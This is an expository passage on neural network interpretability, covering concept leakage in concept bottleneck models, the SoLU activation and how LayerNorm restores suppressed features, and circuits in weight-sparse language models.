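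Leakage can also arise without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images of handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer to both was always no. A second network learned from these scores alone to tell odd digits from even ones with 69 percent accuracy, where chance was 50 percent. The concept network had never trained on the odd-or-even task, but its scores were still informative because each depends on how far an image lies from the concept's boundary, and so preserves some of the arrangement of the data. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes this as projecting the data onto fewer dimensions, which keeps part of its structure.

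Mahinpei and colleagues then used meaningless concepts, each of which divided the images by a random plane through the space of pixel values. With the scores for two such concepts, a model told odd digits from even ones with 72 percent accuracy. With 100 it reached 92 percent, close to the 99 percent of a model given the pixels. When the 100 scores were rounded to yes or no, accuracy was 78 percent. Rounding therefore removes only part of the leakage, because each answer still shows which side of a plane an image lies on, and many answers together locate the image fairly well.

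Havasi and colleagues measured how leakage affects the concepts. They trained models to identify 200 species of bird through 112 concepts. A joint model with a low weight on concept accuracy predicted all 112 concepts correctly for only 0.1 percent of images, but it predicted the species correctly for 82.1 percent. When the researchers corrected the concepts, the accuracy of the joint models fell. Corrections remove the leaked information, but they may also give the last step values that were rare in training.

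Their alternative trains the last step on true yes-or-no labels and predicts each concept using the ones already predicted, so it can learn, for example, that fur and scales exclude each other. It got every concept right for 81.4 percent of the images and the species right for 81.7 percent. It also improved when the experimenters corrected its concepts. At least when the concepts are sufficient for the task, preventing this kind of leakage reduces accuracy only slightly.

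*Chat-CBM* (2025) replaces the last step with a frozen large language model. In the version with labelled concepts, the language model receives the names of concepts that score above 0.5. This discards the difference between scores of 0.61 and 0.64, but the decision now takes place inside another dense network.

### Whether using fewer concepts reduces leakage

If leakage comes from combining many slightly informative scores, a sparse last layer should reduce it. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, make this case, starting with a theorem about random concepts. Suppose a network represents each input as d numbers, and each of k concepts is a random weighted sum of them. Let w be the weights of any linear classifier on the original numbers and λ_max their largest variance in any direction (when w is compared with directions of unit length). The average squared error of the best imitation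 that uses only the k concepts is then at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\|w\|^2 \quad\text{for } k<d,$$

and zero for k ≥ d. With d random sums, one can solve for the original d numbers, so a last layer on top of them can do anything it could have done without the concepts. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concepts mean anything.

Srivastava and colleagues propose to limit the number of effective concepts, or NEC, which is the average number of non-zero weights per class in the last layer:

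$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{W_{ij}\neq 0\},$$

where C is the number of classes and W holds the last layer's weights. Their own model gets candidate concepts from a language model and uses an object detector to check which ones appear in each training image. It then trains the concept scores on those labels and fits the last layer with the solver that Wong and colleagues developed. To reach an NEC of 5, they relax the penalty until the layer is about the right size and prune the smallest weights.

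The table compares the accuracy of random concepts, VLG-CBM and LF-CBM at an NEC of 5. LF-CBM is an earlier method that also takes its concepts from a language model. CLIP is a network trained to match images with text.

| Images and underlying network | Random concepts | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
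| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

In most rows, random concepts do far worse than chosen ones, which supports the claim that a limit of five restricts leakage. The exception is the last row, where random concepts on top of ResNet-18 gave 68.9 percent accuracy in identifying bird species, 15 points above LF-CBM's named concepts and within 7 points of VLG-CBM. The limit also applies to each class separately, so 200 species with five concepts each can together use all 512 random concepts.

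The performance of random concepts seems to depend on what the dense network has already learned. With random concepts, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 41.5 percent on ImageNet but 17.6 percent on Places365, a dataset of scenes. The datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. But if a network has already separated the classes, five arbitrary readings of its activations may be enough to tell them apart, and a penalty on the last layer cannot prevent that.

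Sparsity more clearly improves the accuracy of short explanations. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in several bird classifiers. This changed 0.12 percent of VLG-CBM's decisions, 49 percent of LF-CBM's and over 80 percent for two other methods without a limit on NEC. A list of five concepts therefore describes nearly all of VLG-CBM's last step but omits much of what determines the other models' answers. These results don't show that each of the five scores reflects only the concept in its name, and neither does higher accuracy than random concepts.

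*AnyBottle* (2026) reduces the number of concepts further by choosing them from an unsupervised pool, such as the latents of a sparse autoencoder, and using fewer for easy inputs than for hard ones. Each round looks at cases where the bottleneck and a black-box classifier disagree, and adds the concept that best accounts for the bottleneck's remaining failures. Across eight image and text datasets, the resulting models had accuracy close to the black box's and used fewer concepts than comparable methods. Because the method picks concepts that help match the black box, it could pick one for the useful information it leaks.

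### Information that the named concepts leave out

More recent work has tried to limit leakage directly. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that a score can predict a concept and still contain other information. They add a training term that limits each part of the bottleneck to information relevant to its own concept. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) proposes an information-theoretic measure of leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues against treating all leakage as undesirable.

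If a model's named concepts are incomplete, it needs some other source of information. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task whose answer depended on three independent concepts, and trained a joint model that had only two of them. The model performed almost perfectly because its scores for those two concepts also carried information about the third. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept did not reliably help. The unit often failed to represent that concept, and sometimes contained information about the other two instead.

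Havasi and colleagues had more success with an extra path made of yes-or-no variables that have no assigned meaning. They also estimate how much the model needs this path, with a completeness score:

$$\frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}.$$

The score is the information that the concepts c give about the answer y, divided by the information that the concepts and the input x together give about y. A score of 1 means the input adds no information about y beyond what the concepts give. For the birds, the score rose to 1 as the researchers added groups of concepts. Correcting the named concepts still worked well in models with the extra path, although it worked less well for the birds at first.

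An unrestricted residual path is riskier. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026) point out that the residual often stays the same when a user corrects a concept, so it may still carry the original mistake. They model the concepts and the residual together as a multivariate Gaussian, so that correcting one changes the expected value of the other. If a concept and a residual variable both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, raising the concept by 1 raises the expected residual by 0.8. The residual remains unnamed, but correcting a named concept now also adjusts the part of the residual that varies with it.

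Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply a similar design to Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. An annotation system labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the model chooses its output, a concept module splits its internal state h into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon,$$

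where k̂ is a weighted sum of directions for known concepts, û is a similar sum for a much larger set of unknown concepts, and ε is the residual. The final layer is linear, so the score of each possible output word also splits exactly into three contributions. This would be true however poor the concepts were, because ε is by definition whatever the other two parts leave out. To keep the residual small, training drops it at random and rewards the unknown concepts for reproducing what the known ones miss.

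Madsen and colleagues measure how much of the output passes through the module with

$$\text{concept contribution} = \frac{|K|+|U|}{|K|+|U|+|E|},$$

where K, U and E are the contributions of the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual to a word's score. They report that this share rises as they train with more computing power. But it counts known and unknown concepts alike. If K is 1, U is 8 and E is 1, the concept contribution is 90 percent, although named concepts supply only a tenth of the total. A reader who wants to know how much of an output has a named explanation needs K's share separately.

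The known concepts can leak as well. To counter this, Madsen and colleagues replace the predicted concept activations with the true labels for part of training, and they penalise linear dependence between the known and unknown parts. They choose a linear measure because the output layer is linear. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that concepts could still be predicted from one another's representations in a model that had removed the correlations between them. The concept module accounts for only 4 percent of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the network that computes the module's inputs makes up most of the rest.

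One could test whether a named concept is the only route for its information by deleting its term from the sum and seeing whether the model still writes about it. The method Madsen and colleagues use to suppress a concept goes further, pushing the model's internal state away from the concept across several layers and lowering the scores of words associated with it. Successful suppression therefore shows that people can control the output, but not how much of the concept would have reached the output through the unknown concepts or the residual if only its term had been deleted.

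## An activation function designed to give features their own neurons

A sparse last layer or a concept bottleneck leaves most of the network as dense as before. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to make the hidden neurons themselves easier to interpret. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. The MLP neurons of language models are often polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated features. Despite considerable effort, the researchers had made almost no progress in interpreting those in the earliest layers. They therefore changed the activation function, which turns each neuron's input into its output, so that training would be more likely to give each feature its own neuron.

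### How SoLU favours single neurons

Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, which is roughly x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the neuron's own input, so no neuron affects its neighbours. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, replaces it with a softmax over the whole layer:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \text{softmax}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

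The softmax divides a total of 1 among the neurons, and the exponential gives larger inputs a disproportionate share. The input (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.79, 0, 0, 0), so a feature that has one strong neuron passes through almost unchanged. The input (1, 1, 1, 1) has the same sum but shrinks to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). In (4, 1, 4, 1), the two large values each get nearly half of the softmax total, and the result is about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02).

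SoLU changes the model itself without adding a penalty term, so the training objective is still the task loss alone, with no λ to set. The architecture encourages sparsity because a feature spread over many neurons comes out weaker than the same feature concentrated in one. The activations are only approximately sparse, since SoLU shrinks small ones without setting them to zero.

### Performance and ratings

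With SoLU alone, neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The superposition hypothesis predicts such a loss, since discouraging useful superposition should make a model worse.

Elhage and colleagues then followed SoLU with a LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides the result by their standard deviation. They expected this to correct the scale of the activations and help training, and it eliminated the loss in performance from using SoLU. Across models of 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters, each SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. The SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions, with no consistent difference on the other tests.

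Three authors then rated neurons from models of five sizes, without knowing which model each neuron came from. At each size, they rated 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary one. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading about 20 text snippets that strongly activated it. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, about 60 percent of SoLU neurons met this standard, compared with about 35 percent of ordinary ones.

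At 64 layers the figures were 42 and 33 percent. With 60 neurons from each model, that difference of about five neurons could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater cannot recognise in two minutes, but they do not know the reason. The result for smaller models is more secure because a similar gap appeared at each size. However, SoLU did not produce the whole gap, since a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two.

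Evidence other than the ratings also supported some of the interpretations. In a one-layer model, a neuron's output weights show fairly directly which tokens (words or pieces of words) it makes more likely to come next. One neuron was active on base64, a way of writing data as text, and its weights made tokens that mix upper and lower case, as base64 does, more likely. In larger models, separate neurons in early layers responded to "die" in German, in Dutch and in Afrikaans.

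### How LayerNorm restores what SoLU suppresses

The raters looked at activations before LayerNorm, while the rest of the model receives them after it. This difference matters because LayerNorm can undo the suppression. SoLU turns the spread-out pattern (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) into four values of about 0.18 and four zeros. Their mean and standard deviation are both about 0.09, so LayerNorm turns each 0.18 into +1 and each zero into −1. Without SoLU, the mean and standard deviation would both be 0.5, and LayerNorm would produce the same values.

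To see what happens in general, let S be the sum of the exponentials and let v be the vector with entries v_i = x_i · exp(x_i). SoLU(x) is then v/S. Dividing every entry by S also divides the mean and the standard deviation by S, so

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \frac{v/S - \text{mean}(v)/S}{\text{sd}(v)/S} = \frac{v-\text{mean}(v)}{\text{sd}(v)} = \text{LN}(x\cdot \exp(x)).$$

The softmax's denominator, which shrank the spread-out pattern, has no effect on the rest of the model. As Elhage and colleagues point out, a model with the activation x · exp(x) would behave identically, and only the activations visible before LayerNorm would differ. (The same rescaling can affect pruning experiments, unless the experimenter freezes LayerNorm's mean and standard deviation.)

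SoLU still changes the computation because the exponential lets a large input dominate smaller ones. The table shows three inputs to a layer of eight neurons.

| Input | After SoLU | After SoLU and LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| One strong neuron: (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 3.55, then seven zeros | 2.65, then −0.38 seven times |
| Spread-out pattern: (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.18 four times, then four zeros | 1 four times, then −1 four times |
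| Pattern with another strong neuron: (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 4) | 0.04 four times, three zeros, then 3.19 | −0.36 four times, −0.40 three times, then 2.65 |

In the last row the pattern has almost disappeared. The gap between its neurons and the silent ones is 0.04, compared with 2 when the pattern appears alone. This fits Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis that SoLU creates two tiers of features: those with their own neurons, which dominate whenever they are present, and the rest, which have a large effect only when no feature from the first tier is active.

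The first two rows show why a person could miss the second tier. Before LayerNorm, the first neuron is 19 times as active on its own strong feature as on the spread-out pattern. Someone who sorts texts by that activation will see those with the strong feature at the top of the list and may dismiss the rest as noise. After LayerNorm the ratio is only 2.65, so later layers receive a substantial signal from the pattern.

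The cancellation is not exact, because implementations of LayerNorm add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. The constant matters most in wide layers, where the softmax divides its total among more neurons. Suppose a layer has 3,072 neurons, half with input 1 and half with input 0, and the constant is 0.00001, a common default. LayerNorm then outputs about ±0.075, instead of the ±1 it would output without the constant. If the active inputs are 10 instead of 1, it outputs about ±0.72. A model could therefore recover much of a suppressed pattern by learning larger inputs.

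Elhage and colleagues looked for this effect in their trained models by examining texts across a neuron's full range of activation. Among neurons that seemed interpretable, more texts failed to fit the interpretation after LayerNorm than before it, especially where the activation was weak. One team member then sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", mainly as descriptions of body parts. Unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm in the low range. He did the check informally and without blinding, but the effect was so large that the team believed it was real.

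The check shows that the neuron responds to other things, but not how much the model's output depends on those responses. The recovery in performance suggests that the output does depend on them, though LayerNorm may also have improved training in the way the team first intended. Setting the weak activations to zero and measuring how much the loss rises would test this more directly.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, similarly kept only the most active MLP neurons in Gemma 3 4B, a language model that does not use SoLU. This made the layer's output a worse match for the original than a constant would have been, and it changed the model's predictions considerably. But when they trained a linear map to correct the output of the kept neurons, the predictions came closer to the original model's than they did with transcoders. Weak activations therefore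 matter in Gemma, but a fixed correction to the strong ones can make up for much of their effect on the predictions. It is an open question whether this is also true of a SoLU model, where training can favor putting information in weak activations.

### Ratings based on the strongest activations

Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat about the ratings to their paper. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning in general. Further experiments made them less optimistic, particularly about designs that try to give strong activations a single meaning. They now consider such ratings a poor guide for designing monosemantic models.

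The table above shows how a design could do well on the ratings without removing any features. SoLU weakens a spread-out pattern at the point where the raters look, so the pattern no longer appears among the strongest examples. One rater was less willing than the other two to ignore weak activations and found a larger advantage for SoLU, about 60 percent against 20. But this rater, like the others, saw activations from before LayerNorm, so even with a stricter standard they could not see what LayerNorm later amplified.

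The raters also saw few texts in which the proposed rule applied but the neuron was inactive, so they could have labelled a neuron "music" when it responded to only some mentions of music.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar problem in Gemma. They tested how easily the texts that activate a unit can be told apart from other texts. Individual neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents on their strongest activations, but the neurons' scores fell noticeably further than the latents' when the texts were sampled from the full range of activations. A neuron's weaker activations often formed several groups, each with a recognisable theme. Looking only at strong activations can therefore make neurons seem cleaner than they are, even in a model not designed for interpretability.

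Other researchers had already begun using SoLU models because they seemed easier to interpret. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which describes a method for interpreting neurons automatically, uses a six-layer SoLU model because of evidence that more of its neurons each represent a single feature. The same doubt applies to whatever part of that evidence comes from the ratings.

In the original paper, Elhage and colleagues judged SoLU a net gain because it let them understand many more features. They also conceded that the hidden features may be harder to study than in an ordinary model, and that a person who looked only at SoLU activations might wrongly think they had understood everything. SoLU gives researchers more examples of what language models represent, but someone who needs to establish that a model does not use a particular feature may be worse off, because a feature absent from the strong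 activations could still appear in the weak ones.

### Why a sparse neuron can still be polysemantic

A stricter form of sparsity could set the weak activations to exactly zero, leaving LayerNorm nothing to amplify. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, argue that this would still not give each neuron a single meaning. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition because a feature can't be represented by a pattern across several neurons. They found that "individual neurons can be polysemantic even in the absence of superposition". They give no figures for this finding, but they explain it in terms of the loss function.

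Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, ln 2 = 0.69 for a probability of ½, and ln 1,000 = 6.9 for a probability of 1/1,000. Suppose two equally common contexts lead to different next tokens, and only one neuron is available to signal them. When the neuron is inactive, the model's best prediction is an even spread over 1,000 tokens.

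If the neuron responds only to the first context, the loss is 0 there and 6.9 in the second, an average of 3.45. If it responds to both, the model gives each of the two tokens a probability of ½, and the loss is 0.69 in either context. Training therefore strongly favours the shared neuron, even if the contexts have nothing else in common. The difference is so large because cross-entropy is much higher for a context that the model ignores than for one it narrows down to two possibilities.

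Bricken and colleagues use a smaller example with four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for the first context, the model has to split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other contexts, and the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for the first two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Sharing the neuron again gives a lower loss, though by a smaller margin.

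The preference for sharing the neuron disappears under squared error. If the neuron is dedicated to one context, the squared error is 0 in that context and ⅔ in each of the other three, for an average of ½. If the neuron is shared, the error is ½ in every context. The average error is the same either way, which fits Bricken and colleagues' observation that squared error need not favour polysemantic neurons. They concluded that architectural changes could not make a language model fully monosemantic, and turned to sparse autoencoders, which train on squared error.

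Both examples assume that there are fewer neurons than contexts worth telling apart. In the first, adding a second neuron would give each context its own and reduce the loss to zero. If the argument is right, contexts will share neurons when neurons are scarce, and wider layers should reduce the sharing. But a real language has so many contexts that neurons will probably still be somewhat scarce at any practical width.

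### Later tests of SoLU and of stricter designs

SoLU and GeLU models performed equally well in the original tests, but they may not have contained the same information. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) used a trained linear layer to connect the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. The loss was higher when SoLU layers fed into GeLU layers than the other way round. They conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers. Their models had only three or four layers, so the result may not apply to large ones.

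LayerNorm does not always recover the performance lost to SoLU, either. In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) added SoLU and LayerNorm to several small image classifiers. Accuracy fell by nearly 50 percent in designs based on MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, but by only about 1 percent in one based on ConvNeXt. In the MobileNetV3 design, the features overlapped more with SoLU than without it, although SoLU is meant to reduce overlap. Hollard and colleagues placed SoLU at the end of each block of layers rather than inside an MLP, and did not test whether people could interpret the features.

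Other designs use a top-k rule to remove weak activations altogether. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied one to the hidden states that pass from layer to layer, keeping only 64 values in all but the last two layers. The units became more selective for particular tokens, but this selectivity fell sharply in the last two layers, where the rule did not apply.

The activation function hurt performance more than Takahashi and colleagues suggest. In their 24-layer models, it raised perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, where lower is better) from 11.76 to 14.96 with 1,024 hidden dimensions and from 9.33 to 11.63 with 2,048. The smaller model's accuracy on the easier half of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 56.3 to 30.5 percent, although they describe its declines on ARC as small. Guessing among four answers would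 give about 25 percent.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, got better results with a top-k rule on the MLP neurons. Their main model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. In each MLP layer, 8 of 8,192 neurons stay active at any position. No LayerNorm comes between these neurons and the output weights, so the model can't use one to scale small activations back up, as it could with SoLU.

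They tested 100 neurons by having a language model describe each one from its strongest examples and then use the description to sort 20 new texts, half of which activated the neuron. The model sorted 86.6 percent of the texts correctly, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The score was 60.5 percent for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7 percent for a dense model with the same number of neurons, so most of the gain came from sparsity rather than width. This is a better test than the SoLU ratings because it uses new texts and includes some that don't activate the neuron. It is still weighted towards strong activations, since the researchers chose the active texts in proportion to how strongly they activated the neuron.

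The sparse model matched the dense model's loss partly because it was wider, with eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model's 1,024. To test the effect of having fewer neurons, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 percent of each dense neuron's associations. One dense neuron combined four unrelated patterns, including body parts after "own" and time expressions after "upon". Both the superposition hypothesis and Bricken and colleagues' argument predict that a narrower layer will mix features in this way.

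The sparse neurons do not account for everything the model does. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. When the researchers ablated all but 11 MLP neurons, 95 percent of that probability remained. When they ablated only those 11, 20 percent remained, so the other neurons and the attention layers could still produce the answer some of the time. The attention layers kept working in both tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes the LayerNorm effect as a sign that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive for superposition. It recommends constraining the whole network, such as by training with almost all weights at zero.

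## Language models trained with almost all weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model with almost all its weights at zero, then traced how it carries out simple tasks. The sparsity limit applies to the model itself rather than to a description of a finished model. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that sparsity can make a language model understandable.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains why a network might be easier to understand if it had many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to be polysemantic.

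### How training removes the weights

The models are transformers much like GPT-2, trained to predict the next token of Python code. Most have 8 layers and 2,048 residual channels. GPT-4 models generated the training text, which consists of 10 billion tokens of simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens of more typical code.

In each training step, the optimiser first adjusts the weights to reduce the next-token loss, as in ordinary training. A top-k rule then sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. At the start, every weight may be non-zero. The number of non-zero weights allowed falls steadily over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models.

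A weight set to zero can become nonzero again later in training. The optimiser still computes an update for every weight, and if an update makes a zero weight larger than the smallest nonzero weight, the larger one is kept and the smaller one is set to zero. Each neuron also keeps at least four nonzero weights, because a neuron that loses all its connections stops learning.

This is a hard L0 limit, so it does not shrink the nonzero weights as an L1 penalty would. Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth approximation to an L0 penalty, which gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

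The limit on activations is milder than the limit on weights. At each point in the network, only the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values stay non-zero. Adding some activation sparsity to weight sparsity helped, but a stricter limit reduced performance more than it improved interpretability.

The models also use RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, so zeros stay zero. It can still amplify small values. For example, if a vector has four zeros and four activations of 0.18, each 0.18 becomes 1.41.

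The network has one deliberately dense part, a table with a row and a column for each of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary, or about 4.2 million entries. It adds a score to each possible next token based only on the current one. Without it, the sparse weights would have to store which tokens usually follow which. The table therefore moves the model's reliance on these token-pair frequencies into weights exempt from the sparsity limit. But this relocation makes the model easier to read, because each entry has a fixed and obvious meaning.

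### Why few connections discourage spreading a concept

Suppose five later neurons use information about whether the text is inside a quotation. They need five weights to read it from one channel, but 50 if it is spread across ten. In a dense model, the extra 45 weights exist anyway, so using them carries no penalty. When the number of non-zero weights is limited, those 45 leave fewer for other computations, so training favours representing the concept in one channel.

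Training with most weights at zero also discourages superposition. When two neurons store three features in directions 120 degrees apart, reading the second feature takes a weight on each neuron, −0.5 and 0.87, whereas reading a feature with its own neuron takes only one weight. The activations give some evidence of this effect, becoming more concentrated in a few large values as the weights become sparser.

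However, the limit counts each weight once, no matter how much information passes through it. A channel that takes the values 0, 1 and 2 can distinguish three situations through a single weight. A neuron with few inputs can still respond to two unrelated contexts, as Bricken and colleagues argued for models where one neuron is active at a time. An attention head can still read from every earlier token. Any reliance on features that the sparse connections do not show may be found in these places.

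### Extracting a circuit

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python. In one task, it closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it continues with ".add" if a variable was defined earlier as a set, or "+=" if it was defined as a string.

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. Its nodes are individual MLP neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Its edges are the non-zero weights between nodes. These nodes are far smaller than the whole heads and layers used in many earlier circuits.

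The search gives each node a number between −1 and 1 and keeps the node if its number is positive. It then adjusts the numbers to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + c \times \text{number of nodes kept},$$

where c sets how strongly the search prefers small circuits. A node outside the circuit takes its average value over the training data (mean ablation). The same nodes stay in or out for every prompt and every token, so the circuit has to work for the whole task. After the search, the researchers choose the number of nodes that gives a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the correct token.

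The limit on weights constrains the model itself, while the penalty on nodes affects only the description of how it does one task. Because the search tries many combinations of nodes and only has to find one that gives the right answers, it can produce a small circuit that doesn't describe the model accurately. Gao and colleagues also rescale the circuit's final scores before measuring its loss, and they say it is unclear whether this is legitimate in general.

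The researchers preferred mean ablation to activation patching because patching found circuits that left out essential steps. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching misses the part of the circuit that copies the name to where the model uses it.

The circuits in sparse models had roughly one sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary text. Part of this gap comes from how edges are defined. If five nodes feed five others, a dense model has 25 edges between them even if most of the weights don't matter, while a sparse model might have six. Still, a person following the computation has fewer connections to check in the sparse model. An independent replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes instead and usually found smaller circuits in sparse models too, but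 it disputes that these circuits show what the unpruned models compute.

A circuit that performs a task on its own is sufficient for the task. To test whether the circuit was also necessary, Gao and colleagues ablated it and kept the rest of the model. Performance on the task collapsed, so the rest of the model could not perform the task equally well without the circuit. This does not show that the circuit's nodes are specific to the task. Li and Subramani's circuits in dense models also mattered for their own tasks, but they mattered about as much for other tasks.

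### Closing a string

The circuit for closing a string is small enough to describe completely. In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in four steps:

1. The opening token activates one residual channel if the mark is double and another if it is single.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. One is active for either mark and so detects that there is a quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
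3. Many layers later, an attention head uses the detector to decide where to look and copies the type of mark from that position to the end of the text.
4. The sign of the copied value raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The third step works because an attention head computes where to attend separately from what to copy. The head compares each earlier token's key with a query from the current token. Suppose the opening mark's key scores 5 and the keys of 20 other tokens each score 0. The softmax then puts e⁵/(e⁵ + 20), or 88 percent, of the attention on the opening mark. If the value there is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs 0.88 or −0.88, and the tokens in between have almost no effect.

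This account assumes that the query is the same for every token. The researchers tested this by fixing the query at a constant across all the training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero, so a constant reproduces most of what the query does, even outside the task.

They also checked the head's output channel on ordinary code, where it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. Unlike the SoLU ratings, this check covers weak activations as well as strong ones. The researchers say they picked this channel as an especially clean example and that others are less clean.

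The circuit's main components have 41 edges in all, but the drawing shows only nine edges, so it leaves out at least 32 of them. Understanding everything these components do would require tracing those too. That is manageable with 41 edges, but in a dense model each component would have thousands.

### Counting brackets

In the bracket-counting task, the model must close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat, or two if it is nested inside another list. The circuit begins with channels that respond to opening brackets. An attention head in an early layer attends almost evenly to the text, averages this signal and writes the result to a residual channel that represents nesting depth. A later head turns the depth into a signal that the list is nested, and the model then predicts two brackets.

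A depth counter should add up the open brackets, but this circuit averages them, which suggests ways to make the model fail. The made-up numbers below illustrate this for a model that predicts two closing brackets whenever the average is above 0.07.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One bracket (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets (right) |
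| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | Two brackets (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues found both failures in the real model. A stray bracket in a code comment made it close a flat list with two brackets, and a very long nested list made it predict only one. The second failure occurred in the unpruned model and in dense models of similar ability. In the unpruned model, it closely followed the activation of the depth channel.

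These predictions are stronger evidence than the size of the circuit. The search rewarded small circuits with low task loss, so it would have produced one even if the model normally worked in some other way. It did not reward circuits for failing on long lists. If the unpruned model had kept an exact count, the error the researchers predicted would not have happened.

The test also shows that "nesting depth" describes the channel well only on short examples. The model relies on how common opening brackets are in the text so far. Following the connections lets a reader correctly predict the model's behavior on long lists, where the label alone would mislead them.

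The failure is stronger evidence for the averaging step than for every node in the circuit, because any circuit that averaged brackets would fail in the same way. The drawing is also incomplete. It shows 6 channels, with 283 edges to the rest of the network, but omits 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons that account for another 1,217 edges.

Some of the parts omitted from the drawing duplicate parts that it includes. A head in the next layer computes nearly the same depth signal and strengthens it. To simplify the circuit, the researchers ablated that layer's contribution and scaled up the earlier one. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition when the second part does something different. To check for this, they replaced the second contribution with a multiple of the first, which raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 for removing it. The second signal is therefore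 mostly a copy, but someone who ablated only the first layer's contribution might underestimate how much the model depends on bracket density.

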